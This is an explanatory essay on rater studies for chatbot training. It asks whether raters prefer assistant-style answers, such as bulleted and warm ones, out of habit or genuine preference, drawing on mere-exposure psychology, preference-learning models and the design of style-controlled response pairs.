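# Separating Habituated Taste from Genuine Preference in Rater Studies

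## How chatbot use can change what raters like

Chatbot developers rank models and train new ones using preference data, which records how raters score a chatbot's responses or choose between two of them. Many raters now use chatbots themselves, and the responses they judge look much like the ones they read at work or at home. A high rating may therefore reflect a habituated taste, meaning that the rater likes some feature because they have seen it often. Anyone who uses ratings to judge whether a response was good has to separate that taste from a preference with better grounds.

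Suppose someone asks whether cooked rice can go in the freezer, and a rater sees two answers. The first reads:

> Great question! Yes, you can absolutely freeze cooked rice.
>
> **How to freeze it safely**
> - **Cool:** within an hour
> - **Store:** in a sealed bag, for up to a month
> - **Reheat:** until it is steaming all the way through
>
> Would you like some ideas for using it up?

The second is plain:

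> Yes. Cool it within an hour, freeze it in a sealed bag and use it within a month. Reheat it until it is steaming all the way through.

The answers give the same facts, but the first adds assistant style, which is the recurring form of chatbot answers (their length, headings, bullet points, stock phrases, warmth and closing offers) rather than their content.

A rater who has used a chatbot daily for six months might choose the first answer for several largely unrelated reasons. The bullet points may make the steps easier for anyone to follow while cooking, or practice may have made this layout quicker for her to read. She may have received hundreds of correct answers in this form and now treat the form as a sign of correctness. The greeting may please her, or the plain answer may seem curt because she has come to expect a different style. She may also have liked lists and friendly prose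 before she ever used a chatbot, and taken to chatbots partly for that reason. The study would record the same choice in every case. Faster reading is especially hard to classify as habit or preference, because it came from exposure but does benefit the rater.

The style effect is how much more often raters choose the assistant-style version over a plain version with the same content. Exposure is how much chatbot output a person has read or used, and the exposure effect is the change it causes in that person's style effect. The style effect can be large even if there is no exposure effect, because people may have liked bullet points before they used chatbots.

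### How a taste becomes a training target

To train on preference data, developers usually fit a reward model, a second model that takes a question and a response and returns a score. The common statistical form, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the difference between two scores into a probability of choice:

P(rater picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead raises a response's chance to about 73%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting the scores until these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. The developer then trains the assistant to write responses that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A newer method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the assistant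 on the compared pairs without a separate reward model, but the raters' choices still steer the result.

If raters pick the bulleted rice answer 60 times in 100, the fitted lead is about 0.4, whatever their reasons for picking it. The next assistant then writes more bulleted answers, so its users read more of them, and some of those users become raters. Later assistants can in this way be trained toward a taste that earlier chatbots created, but only if reading bulleted answers makes people like them more, which needs separate evidence.

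### Four effects of exposure

Increased liking is only one possible result of exposure. In "habituated taste", "habituated" means "made customary", but psychologists use "habituation" for nearly the opposite, a response that fades with repetition.

The mere exposure effect is an increase in liking after repeated contact with something, without any new information about its merits. One common explanation is processing fluency. Repetition makes a thing easier to take in, and people either enjoy that ease or mistake it for a quality of the thing itself. Hedonic habituation is the opposite effect, in which pleasure declines with repetition. For example, a user may be irritated by "Great question!" after reading it forty times. Some trials have found that chatbots become less appealing with use.

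Chatbot use can also raise a rater's standard, so that she requires higher quality before she calls a response acceptable, even if her liking for a given style stays the same. Psychologists describe this as a shift in adaptation level, the neutral point, set by past experience, against which people judge new things as good or poor. Votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare two anonymous answers, give some evidence of such a rise. Lastly, raters can learn from their mistakes, and someone who has acted on a confident, neatly formatted but wrong answer may check the content more carefully next time.

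| Effect of exposure | Choice between assistant-style and plain versions | Other signs in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Mere exposure | Assistant style wins more often | Largest gains among the least exposed; no matching gain in usefulness |
| Hedonic habituation | Assistant style wins less often | Preference recovers after a break |
| Rising standard | May not change | The same stored response scores lower than it once did, in either style |
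| Better judgement | Can move either way | Choices agree more often with independent checks |

Several of these changes can occur in the same person. A style effect that stays flat over six months may mean that nothing happened, or that growing familiarity and growing irritation cancelled out. Scores can also change while choices stay the same. A heavy user whose standards have risen may give both rice answers a 3 where she once gave them a 4, and still prefer the bulleted one by the same margin. Pairwise choices alone would not show that change, and scores alone might make it look as if she had lost her taste for the style.

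### What the psychological experiments found

The classic evidence comes from the first experiment in psychologist Robert Zajonc's *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (1968). Zajonc showed 72 people invented "Turkish" words on cards, for about two seconds at a time, and had them repeat each word aloud. Each participant saw two words once, two twice, and others 5, 10 or 25 times, but didn't see two more until the end. Zajonc rotated the words, so that a word one person saw often was rare or new for another. He then told participants that the words were adjectives and asked them to guess, on a seven-point scale, how good or bad each word's meaning was. All twelve words received better ratings after 5, 10 or 25 showings than after two or fewer.

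Practice in pronouncing the words could have explained this, so Zajonc repeated the experiment with Chinese-like characters that participants only looked at. The effect appeared for eleven of the twelve characters. When participants rated how much they might like men shown in yearbook photographs, it appeared for nine of the twelve photographs. In a fourth experiment, he measured skin conductance, a sign of arousal, while 14 people repeatedly saw the invented words. The response shrank with repetition and levelled off after seven or eight showings, which is habituation in the psychologists' sense. Other participants had rated these same words more highly the more often they saw them, so a reaction can evidently fade while liking grows.

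Liking in these experiments rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of showings, so going from 10 to 100 showings would raise liking about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. Zajonc used this to explain why other researchers had found no effect when they repeated ordinary English words. People had already seen those words thousands of times, so ten more showings added little. If the same pattern holds for chatbot answers, an extra week of use should have little effect on a heavy user's taste and much more on a newcomer's.

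Liking may eventually fall with repeated exposure. Zajonc cited an older study in which listeners found unfamiliar rhythms unpleasant, came to like them, and grew indifferent with further repetition. In *A re-examination of the mere exposure effect*, Montoya, Horton and colleagues (2017) tested for such a decline using 268 curves from 81 articles. They fitted a term for the number of exposures and a term for its square. The first was positive and the second negative, which fits an inverted U, where liking rises and then falls. This is not conclusive evidence of a fall, because a curve that only flattens also tends to produce a negative squared term. The pattern held for visual material but not for sounds, and the team concluded that no existing theory adequately explains the results.

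If liking follows an inverted U, rising with exposure and then falling, a study with only two groups can miss the effect. Newcomers on the rising side of the curve and heavy users on the falling side can show the same average liking, even though exposure first raised it and then lowered it. Detecting the curve requires at least three levels of exposure.

The effect of repeated exposure on liking is also less reliable than its reputation suggests. *Study challenges idea that we prefer faces we've seen more often* (Young, 2022) describes four experiments by Jason Chow of Vanderbilt University and colleagues, each with about 50 younger and 50 older adults. Participants saw neutral faces a varying number of times and then rated how much they would like each person. The team reported substantial evidence against any effect of repetition. The ratings did show a preference for younger faces, so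 the procedure could detect differences in liking. The result may not extend beyond faces, since people may hesitate to say that they dislike someone on sight.

Chatbot use differs considerably from these experiments. Zajonc's participants saw the identical word up to 25 times, whereas a chatbot user sees a new answer each time and only the form repeats. The words were also meaningless and brought no reward, while chatbot answers solve problems, so a person may come to like their form because they associate it with getting help. Zajonc raised the same difficulty about studies of contact between social groups, where contact often came with cooperation and other rewards. Even if studies firmly established that exposure to chatbot answers makes raters like their form more, repetition alone might not be the cause.

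### Raters favour typical text

The nearest evidence from preference data concerns typicality, or how predictable a text is. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, wanted to explain why trained assistants give such similar answers when asked for a joke or a story. They proposed that part of the cause lies in the raters, who favour familiar-looking text, and named this tendency typicality bias. Their model splits the reward for a response y to a prompt x into parts:

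r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is the response's real usefulness for the task and ε is noise. The middle term is the log-probability of the response under a base model, a language model trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. If α is above zero, raters favor more predictable responses even when usefulness is equal.

To estimate α, the team used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people scored each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, the more predictable response tended to get the higher helpfulness score. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of about 0.07. Each standard deviation of difference in predictability multiplied the odds that the more predictable response would get the higher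 helpfulness score by 1.42 to 1.47.

A bias of this size matters because training can amplify it. Zhang and colleagues put their reward into the standard RLHF objective, where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the base model, and derived the assistant that would be optimal:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y) / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

For example, two jokes might be equally useful, but one twice as probable as the other under the base model. If α equals β, then γ is 2 and the trained assistant produces the more probable joke four times as often as the other. A weaker penalty makes this ratio larger.

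None of this yet shows a habit learned from chatbots. A base model's probabilities reflect the text it learned from, most of it ordinary writing, so α measures a liking for what is typical of text in general. This can differ from what is typical of a chatbot. In the rice example, the answer with a greeting, bold labels and an offer of more help is typical of a chatbot, but a cookery book would be more likely to print the plain version. The distinction is blurred because recent base models have probably learned from some chatbot output on the web. In a second check, Zhang and colleagues found that the preferred response was the more predictable one more often than chance in four further datasets, by 4 to 12 percentage points. One of these contains human choices between summaries from 2020, two years before ChatGPT appeared, so a chatbot habit could hardly explain the result there. However,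 the second check did not hold correctness equal, and another of its datasets contains labels from GPT-4 instead of humans.

Two equally correct answers can still differ in quality. A clear, well-ordered answer is often easier to predict than a muddled one with the same facts, and a rater who prefers it is responding to a real difference. Some of α may therefore reflect a preference for clarity.

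In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) use a measure closer to chatbot familiarity. They scored how predictable short stories were to a trained assistant and to its base model, then took the difference. This largely removes ordinary typicality and leaves what the training made more predictable. For the OLMo-2 family of open models, stories by the base model were harder for the trained model to predict than for the base model, by 0.434 nats per token (a nat is a unit of surprise). Stories written after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, were easier for the trained model by 0.121, and those written after DPO by 0.567. Much of the variation between stories was common to both model families in the study, which the researchers interpret as shared chatbot style. Their judges were language models, so the results don't measure human taste, but the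 same difference score could be added to a regression on human choices alongside the base-model term.

A positive weight on chatbot familiarity would by itself be weak evidence that chatbot use had changed raters' tastes. Developers train assistants to write what earlier raters chose, so chatbot-like text should appeal even to raters who have never used a chatbot, provided their tastes resemble those of the earlier raters. If the taste were learned from chatbots, the weight would grow with the rater's own exposure. Researchers can't check this using HelpSteer's scores or the 2020 summaries without a record of what each rater had been reading.

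## Deciding what will count as a genuine preference

A full record of each rater's reading could show that chatbot use had made her fonder of bulleted answers, but not that the new fondness was a mistake. Many people dislike coffee or olives at first and come to like them through repetition, and we don't call their enjoyment false. A habituated taste can also be a genuine preference, if "genuine" means that it meets whatever criterion the study has set.

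Researchers need to decide what will count as a genuine preference before they see any results, because the same figures can support opposite conclusions. Suppose heavy users pick the bulleted answer about rice in 70% of comparisons and newcomers pick it in 55%. A team that believes chatbots spoil people's taste could treat the newcomers' figure as the true one and attribute the other 15 points to habit. Another team, believing that people learn from use, could treat the heavy users as better informed and conclude that newcomers undervalue bullet points by 15 points.

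### Learning to use a style, or settling for it

The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker offered a reason to trust acquired tastes in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977). They proposed treating tastes as stable over time and much the same from person to person, and explaining changes in behaviour by changes in prices, incomes and skills. One of their main examples is music. A listener wants music appreciation, M, which she produces from listening time, t, and a stock of skill, S, that her past listening has built up:

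M = f(t, S)

As S grows, each hour of listening yields more appreciation, so she listens more, but her underlying taste for appreciation hasn't changed.

The faster reader of bulleted answers fits this account well. Suppose practice has cut the time a daily user needs to find a fact in a bulleted answer from 20 seconds to 12, while a plain answer still takes her 15. A newcomer would then prefer the plain answer and the daily user the bulleted one, although both want a quick answer. The account is testable here because it predicts a gain in speed or understanding, which researchers can measure. Without that measurement, they could redescribe any new liking as a hidden skill.

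In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster used the term adaptive preference for cases where what a person wants shifts to match what she can get, through a process she neither notices nor controls. The title comes from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster distinguished adaptation from learning, and one way he told them apart was by whether the preference reverses when circumstances do. Someone who prefers the town while she lives there and the country once she moves back has adapted to her surroundings, whereas someone who has learned from living in both keeps her preference when she moves.

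Chatbot users are less constrained than the fox who couldn't reach the grapes, because they can usually ask for plain prose. But a rater whose workplace assistant answers everything in bullet points may stop wanting anything else, and repeated exposure could have a similar effect even when plain answers are easy to get. Her choices alone wouldn't show whether she had learned to use the style or settled for it.

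### Five possible criteria

The simplest criterion, prior taste, counts what a rater preferred before she used chatbots as her genuine preference. Chatbot exposure can't have produced that preference, and researchers need it anyway as a baseline for estimating the exposure effect. But the criterion defers to raters when they know the least about chatbots. A newcomer may dislike an unfamiliar layout that would serve her well, or enjoy a greeting only because it is new. Her earlier taste also came from exposure, to newspapers, textbooks and web pages.

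In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill held that the better of two pleasures is the one preferred by all, or almost all, who have experienced both. David Hume had asked for more in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), where the standard is the joint verdict of judges who combine good sense with fine perception, practice, wide comparison and freedom from prejudice. Requiring experience makes sense for a rater study, since someone who knows only one style can't really compare two. However, the practice that qualifies a judge may also habituate her. A heavy user who has read a great deal of ordinary prose and thousands of chatbot answers passes Mill's test, yet her taste is the one in doubt. Mill knew that some people who have enjoyed higher pleasures drift to lower ones, and replied that they had lost the capacity for the higher. The problem with this reply is that a researcher could use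 it to disqualify any judge whose preference he thinks is wrong.

Under a third criterion, benefit, a preference is genuine if the response the rater chooses also helps her more, for example because the rice is safe to eat or she doesn't regret the decision. This is close to what developers hope to learn from ratings, and outcome studies can test it without relying on the rater's understanding of herself. But someone, usually the researcher, has to decide which benefits count. For a joke or a short story, the reader's enjoyment may be most of the benefit, which again raises the question of whether to trust that enjoyment. Benefit can also depend on exposure, as it does for the practised reader of bulleted answers, so a preference may be genuine for her but wrong for a newcomer.

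Researchers could instead let the rater decide, by telling her how her taste arose and asking whether she stands by it. This endorsement criterion distinguishes a taste she is glad to have acquired from one she would rather be rid of. Its main weakness is that the explanation may change the taste researchers want to examine. She may also endorse a preference out of the same habit that produced it. And a truthful explanation is hard to give, because even a good experiment estimates the average effect of exposure on a group, not how much of one rater's liking came from it.

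The last criterion is whether the rater's liking for the style persists through a washout, a period in which she stops using chatbots. If the liking fades, it depended on the habit; if it survives, it has some other support. This criterion is appealing because of Elster's point about reversibility, but it can produce errors in both directions. Skills also fade without practice, so a preference based on real ease of reading could fail the test. A habituated taste could pass it, because a habit can long outlast its cause.

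### Repeated exposure to good and bad paintings

The experiments that come closest to this problem used paintings. Cutting (2003) assembled 66 pairs of Impressionist pictures. The pictures in each pair were by the same artist and similar in style, period and subject. To estimate how often people had seen each picture, he and an assistant searched Cornell University's libraries and found 4,232 appearances of them in 980 books. He then asked 166 students which picture in each pair they liked better. They chose the more often published one 59% of the time, although they claimed to recognise fewer than 3% of the pictures.

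This result can't separate exposure from quality, because better pictures may simply get into more books. Cutting therefore tried some of the pairs on children aged six to nine, who had seen little Impressionist art. They chose the more published picture 51% of the time, about chance. They weren't guessing, since different age groups tended to like the same pictures, apparently the ones with brighter colours. Cutting took this as support for exposure. A follower of Hume could reply that children haven't yet had the practice needed to see quality. The children's choices are also a reason for caution about relying on prior taste in a rater study, because a preference for bright colours comes before exposure to Impressionism but is hardly a better guide to Impressionist art.

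In his final experiment, Cutting changed how often students saw the pictures. Over 21 lectures in a course on perception, he showed them 51 of the pairs one picture at a time, for about two seconds each and without comment. He showed the less published picture of each pair four times and the more published one once. When 116 students later chose between the two, they picked the more published picture 48% of the time. Students in the original experiment, who had not seen the pictures in class, had picked it 57% of the time for the same pairs. The share of students choosing the more published picture fell in 41 of the 50 pairs where it changed.

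A few two-second glimpses thus seem to have moved choices by nine percentage points, with the quality of the pictures unchanged. The comparison group was a class from two years earlier, so differences between the students could explain some of the shift. Cutting also acknowledged that quality may have contributed alongside exposure. The test came 12 to 84 days after the viewings, which matters for the persistence criterion. A liking produced only by brief repetition can evidently last for weeks, so researchers who use a short washout could mistake it for a genuine preference.

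All of Cutting's pictures were by respected artists. In *Mere Exposure to Bad Art* (2013), Meskin, Phelan and colleagues asked whether people would come to like bad paintings in the same way. They chose landscapes by John Everett Millais, a respected nineteenth-century English painter, and by Thomas Kinkade, a popular American painter whose work one reviewer described as "a kitsch crime against aesthetics". The University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it more?* reports that more than 100 students took part. Midway through their classes, an experimental group saw some paintings once and others four or five times, while a control group saw none. Both groups then rated how much they liked every painting.

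Exposure made people like Kinkade's paintings less. The university reported that liking for Millais's paintings rose, but Meskin, Moore and colleagues (2013), in *How do you know if ‘bad’ art really is bad?*, claim only that it didn't fall as it had for Kinkade's. The drop for Kinkade is therefore the safer finding.

Meskin and colleagues argue that the effect of exposure depends on a work's quality, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people grow to like whatever they see most. Presumably, repeated viewing lets people notice merits or faults they missed at first. Hume similarly wrote that florid, superficial beauty pleases at first but soon palls. If the same holds for text, exposure informs taste as well as distorting it. A heavy user's lasting fondness for bullet points would then be some evidence in their favour, and her irritation with "Great question!" would count against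 that phrase.

Meskin and colleagues also describe a more moderate reading of Cutting's results, in which, when quality is equal, people prefer what they have seen most. Their own experiment does not rule out this reading, which matters most for the rice answers. Two versions with identical content may be close in quality, so familiarity could easily determine which one raters prefer.

The contrast between the two painters also depends on who decided which was bad. The team relied on critical reputation, but a sceptic about artistic quality would say that reputations themselves come from exposure and authority. Margaret Moore, one of the four philosophers, raised this question in The Daily Beacon, a student newspaper. She answered that liking for the paintings judged bad had fallen while liking for the Monets had risen, and that quality was one reason. This reasoning is circular, because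 it uses the fall in liking as evidence that the paintings were bad, when their badness was supposed to explain the fall.

The follow-up work nearly became circular in the same way. Meskin and colleagues considered using the painter Armen Eloyan as another example of bad art, but dropped him after finding that his pictures "grew on us". By their criterion, a bad painting should have become less likeable with exposure. A researcher who discards the bad items that people come to like will always find that exposure lowers liking for bad items. A chatbot study can avoid this only if someone who won't see the preference data classifies the responses as good or poor, on grounds such as factual accuracy, before any rater reads them.

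Cutting, in *Mere Exposure and Aesthetic Realism*, also objected on statistical grounds. He argued that one painter can't represent all bad art, so the design needs at least two bad painters with matching results and two good ones, all from the same period. Otherwise the drop in liking might reflect something particular to Kinkade's pictures. Overexposure could also explain the drop, since liking might start to fall sooner for some pictures than for others. Cutting still accepted that exposure might work differently for good and bad art.

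His reply also addresses whether liking for a repeated item spreads to new items in the same style, as it would have to for habit to affect ratings of new chatbot answers. Cutting cites Monahan, Murphy and Zajonc (2000), who repeatedly showed people particular Chinese characters or polygons. Liking rose most for the exact items shown, but also rose a little for new items of the same type. A taste for a style could grow this way, although probably less than a taste for a repeated picture. Cutting favored showing people many landscapes by one painter and then testing how much they liked his other landscapes. A chatbot version would show raters many bulleted answers and then test how much they liked bulleted answers to new questions.

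### Expert and lay readers of AI prose

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon applied something close to the experienced-judge criterion to AI writing in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025). They recruited 516 college-educated general readers and 28 writers trained in Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes, the usual advanced qualification for American creative writers. The trained writers and several chatbots wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 acclaimed authors. Readers saw unlabelled human and AI excerpts side by side and chose which better matched the author's style and which was the better piece of writing.

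In one condition the chatbots had only instructions and a few examples in the prompt. In the other, the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT by training it further on the complete works of the author it was to imitate. The table gives odds ratios from the 10,920 judgements, where values above 1 favour the AI.

| How the AI learned the style | Question | MFA-trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|---|
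| Prompt only | Closer to the author's style | 0.16 | 1.06 |
| Prompt only | Better writing | 0.13 | 1.82 |
| Fine-tuning on the author's books | Closer to the author's style | 8.16 | 16.65 |
| Fine-tuning on the author's books | Better writing | 1.87 | 5.42 |

The ratios look larger than the margins behind them because each is the AI excerpt's odds of winning divided by the human excerpt's odds. After fine-tuning, the predicted chance that an MFA-trained reader would choose the AI excerpt for quality was 58%. That gives odds of 1.38 for the AI and 0.72 for the human, a ratio of about 1.9. For general readers, the predicted chance was 70%.

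The two groups disagreed most about prose with a recognisable AI style. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97% of the prompt-only excerpts and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompt-only excerpts, MFA-trained readers were less likely to choose those that Pangram scored as more AI-like, while general readers didn't penalise such text. Measured features of style, especially cliché density, accounted for about 16% of the MFA-trained readers' penalty. In the University of Michigan's *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026), Dhillon explains that the experts disliked stock metaphors, over-explained emotions and a smoothness that felt unearned, while general readers gave more weight to clarity and flow.

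If trained readers are the competent judges, general readers were mistaken to like prompt-only AI prose, and training would correct the mistake. The trained readers also agreed with each other far more, as Hume's joint verdict requires. Their agreement on the quality of the prompt-only pairs was 0.41, against 0.08 for general readers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But shared training could produce that agreement without making their judgments correct. Writing programmes expose students to a particular kind of prose for years, and these readers were judging work by writers from the same kind of programme (though never their own). Their taste may be as habituated as anyone's, but to a different kind of prose.

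The study compares readers by literary training, not chatbot use, so it can't show whether general readers came to like AI prose by using chatbots. It does show that the choice of judges can reverse a result. The experts chose AI writing once fine-tuning had removed the familiar style, so they didn't dislike AI writing as such. The chatbots date from 2024, and newer ones may write differently. Expertise is also specific, so a trained novelist has no special authority to judge practical explanations, such as how to freeze rice.

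The same research programme provides indirect evidence on the endorsement criterion. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports that expert judges preferred the human excerpt in 82.7% of comparisons when the AI was only prompted, but preferred the AI excerpt in 62% after fine-tuning. The researchers told writers when an excerpt they had preferred was written by AI, and interviewed 21 of them. Some questioned the standards they had used, and many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing. This isn't a direct test of the criterion, because the writers learned the origin of the text rather than the origin of their taste. But it suggests that disclosure can unsettle a person's judgement, and a rater who withdraws her endorsement while unsettled hasn't necessarily discovered that her first preference was false.

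### Why raters' own reasons can't settle the question

It would be much cheaper to ask raters why they chose the bulleted answer. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tested how closely such reports match what people reward. They used PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people first stated how much qualities such as factuality, helpfulness and creativity mattered to them in an AI's responses. Participants then held several conversations. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant scored every answer from 1 to 100.

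Chen and colleagues compared 29,347 answers, each with others to the same message, controlling for the model that wrote each answer and its position on the screen. Length, which the survey had never asked about, was the feature most strongly associated with a high score. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others scored 5.6 points higher, other measured features being equal. Scores were 1.9 points higher for each standard deviation of lists and headings, and 2.1 points lower for each standard deviation of refusal and disclaimer language.

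These associations show why stated reasons are hard to interpret. Participants saw longer answers as more factual and informative, and answers with lists as more helpful. A rater who says she chose the bulleted answer because it was more helpful may be reporting her impression accurately, but the layout may have created that impression. She can't tell the researcher whether it did so because the list was easier to use or because she was used to lists. Still, the associations don't make the ratings shallow. The median answer had only 57 words, so a longer one may often have been more useful.

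The reasons participants gave for particular choices followed the same pattern. They were associated with how well the participant thought the answer had done on the named quality, with a standardised association of 0.55. Once the analysis controlled for that impression, their association with the answer's length relative to the other answers was only 0.03.

People's general priorities were little better at predicting which measurable features they favoured. Those who said a quality mattered to them gave hardly any extra weight to the text feature the researchers had chosen to represent it, partly because most of those features corresponded poorly to what readers perceived. When Chen and colleagues instead used other participants' impressions of each model, people who valued a quality did favour the models with a reputation for it. Familiarity with language models made no detectable difference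 to how well priorities matched ratings, but only about a tenth of participants were unfamiliar with them.

Concrete comments were more informative. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight, even when the analysis used only requests from earlier conversations. A rater study can therefore benefit from asking "Would you want this shorter?" instead of "How much do you value concision?" The answer describes the rater's taste more precisely, though it doesn't explain where that taste came from.

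A smaller experiment found a similar gap in people's knowledge of their own choices. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, had 50 people make 750 choices about which of two emails they would rather have an AI help them draft. Participants ranked urgency as the most important factor, slightly ahead of the effort of writing the email (average ranks of 2.06 and 2.18). But urgency had no correlation with the emails they chose, while effort had a correlation of about 0.6.

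### Matching the criterion to a design

Different criteria can lead to different conclusions about the same people. In a hypothetical study, newcomers choose the bulleted version in 55% of pairs before they start using a chatbot and in 70% after six months. By then they also make fewer mistakes with bulleted instructions than with plain ones. Most stand by their choice after learning that people tend to like lists more as they use chatbots, but two months after they give up chatbots, they choose the bulleted version in 56% of pairs. By the prior taste and persistence criteria, nearly all of the 15-point rise is only habit. The preference is genuine by the benefit and endorsement criteria, and also by the experienced judges criterion if six months of use is enough to qualify the group.

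Benefit is the most defensible primary criterion for responses with a checkable result, such as instructions and factual answers, because it concerns what the person wanted the response for. Fiction and conversation need another standard. For these, a panel of experienced judges is more informative if the study defines experience without reference to which version the judges prefer. Researchers should state in advance what result would meet their chosen criterion, and report the other criteria separately instead of averaging them all into one score.

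| Criterion | Design that can test it | Result that supports a genuine preference | Main way to be misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior taste | Test raters before their first regular chatbot use, then again later | The later preference matches the earlier one | The early preference was uninformed |
| Experienced judges | Blinded pairs, with judges whose experience of both styles the study has measured | Judges with broad experience of both agree on the same version | Shared training or habit produced the agreement |
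| Benefit | Random assignment to one version, with an outcome measure | The version that raters prefer also leads to better outcomes | The outcome measure leaves out something that matters to the user |
| Endorsement | Explain how exposure can shape taste, then test on new blinded pairs, with a control group that gets no explanation | Raters stand by the preference and keep choosing the same style | The explanation itself changed the preference |
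| Persistence | Random assignment to stop or continue chatbot use, with a washout and a later test | The preference remains in the group that stopped | Habits can last for weeks, and useful skills can fade |

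## Building blinded response pairs that differ only in style

To apply any of these criteria, researchers need to know how strongly a rater prefers assistant style when the content is the same. A style swap measures this. The researcher writes one answer in two styles, as with the rice answers, and asks raters which version they would rather have received. A full study repeats this with many questions:

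1. List the style features in advance and define each one. For the rice answers, the list would include the greeting, the heading, the bold labels, the bullet points and the closing offer.
2. Collect the original answers, half from human writers and half from chatbots, so that neither style belongs to one source.
3. Produce an assistant-style version and a plain version of every answer, using the same person or the same model for both.
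4. Ask people who won't act as raters to check that the two versions give the same facts and advice. Any error in the original belongs in both versions, because a version that corrects it is a better answer. Repair or drop the pairs that fail before collecting any choices.
5. Remove model names, logos and anything else that identifies a source.
6. Put the assistant-style version on the left for a random half of the showings, and shuffle the order of the questions.
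7. Show each rater only one pair per question, since she would recognise the content the second time.
8. After her last choice, ask which versions she thinks a chatbot wrote and how sure she is.

### Deciding what belongs to content

No natural boundary separates style from content, so each study has to define its own. Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, point out that researchers often class sentiment as style, although turning a positive review into a negative one changes what the reader learns. They recommend deciding what must stay the same for a given purpose and treating everything else as style.

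The rice answers contain similar borderline cases. "You can absolutely freeze cooked rice" sounds more certain than "Yes", and a reader might conclude that freezing carries less risk. The closing offer is a stock phrase, but readers also learn from it that more help is available. Researchers can count these features as style if they state this beforehand and apply the rule to every pair.

Software can't yet reliably separate style from content. Wibisono and Wang tested two published tools that turn a sentence into numbers meant to capture only its style, using short reviews of food or drink, half positive and half negative. A classifier given only these numbers could tell whether a review was about food or drink with 96% accuracy for one tool and 97% for the other. If the numbers differ between two versions of a response, the difference may therefore reflect content as well as style, and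 similar numbers don't rule out a difference in content.

Length is the hardest style feature to vary on its own, because longer answers usually contain more information. *RM-Bench* (2024), a test set for reward models, uses three forms of each answer: a short one with only the key information, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one with Markdown formatting, such as headings, bold type and lists. Comparing the two detailed forms isolates the effect of formatting, but the short form differs from them in both length and information. A rater study can use the same three forms and report the effects of length and formatting separately.

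### Why rewriting changes more than style

A language model can produce thousands of rewrites cheaply, but when told to change only the style, it tends to change other things too, a problem known as leakage. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) gives examples based on a short answer about the benefits of exercise. The original answer was that exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The wordier version also recommended at least 30 minutes of activity a day, mentioned the hormone cortisol, and weakened "improves" to "may experience enhanced". A flattering version praised the question at length and named no specific benefits. The numbered list came closest to changing only the style, with the same three benefits as its original in nearly the same words.

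Other style edits can also change content. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (Miletić and Falk, 2026), GPT-3.5 often removed references when it polished paragraphs from research papers. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), the share of refusals rose from 3.5% to 24% when chatbots were given a hidden instruction to answer cautiously. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

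*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) corrects for leakage that occurs whichever way the style changes. For example, models usually fix spelling mistakes whatever the instruction. If a researcher compares a misspelt original with its rewrite, the rewrite benefits from better spelling as well as from any effect of style. RATE therefore has the model rewrite the rewrite back into the original style, then compares the two rewrites, which both have clean spelling, instead of using the original.

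In symbols, let y be an answer and R the score that a reward model gives. Re(y, 1) is a rewrite of y in assistant style and Re(y, 0) a rewrite in plain style. For an answer that was originally in assistant style, the estimated effect of the style is

δ = R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

and for an answer that was originally plain, it is

δ = R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

Averaging the first kind of δ gives the effect of assistant style on answers that already had it, and averaging the second gives the effect on answers that didn't. The overall estimate weights the two averages by the number of answers in each group. The averages can differ because a chatbot may have used bullet points where they suited the material, while a person's connected argument may get worse when a model breaks it into a list. A study that starts only from chatbot answers would not detect this difference.

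Reber and colleagues tested the method on whether a film review begins with a vowel, a feature that shouldn't matter. They added typos only to reviews that did. One of these reviews scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, it also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite would suggest that an opening vowel lowers the score by two points. The second rewrite restored the vowel but kept the corrected spelling, and again scored −5.6, so the RATE estimate for this review was zero. Across the whole set, the RATE estimate stayed near zero as the team added more typos, while the estimate from single rewrites moved further from zero.

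The correction assumes that the accidental changes follow the same pattern in both directions and that they affect the score by the same amount in either style. Assistant style could easily break the first assumption. A model may add a warning or an explanation when asked for a chatbot-like answer, and cut one when asked for plain prose. The two rewrites would then differ in content, and RATE would count the difference as an effect of style. RATE therefore can't replace the check of facts and advice in step 4.

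### Using rewrites with human raters

Reber and colleagues built RATE for reward models, which score each text separately. A human rater comparing two versions only picks one, and another rater may pick the other. Each pair therefore needs several raters, and the style effect is measured as the share of choices that favor one style instead of a difference in scores.

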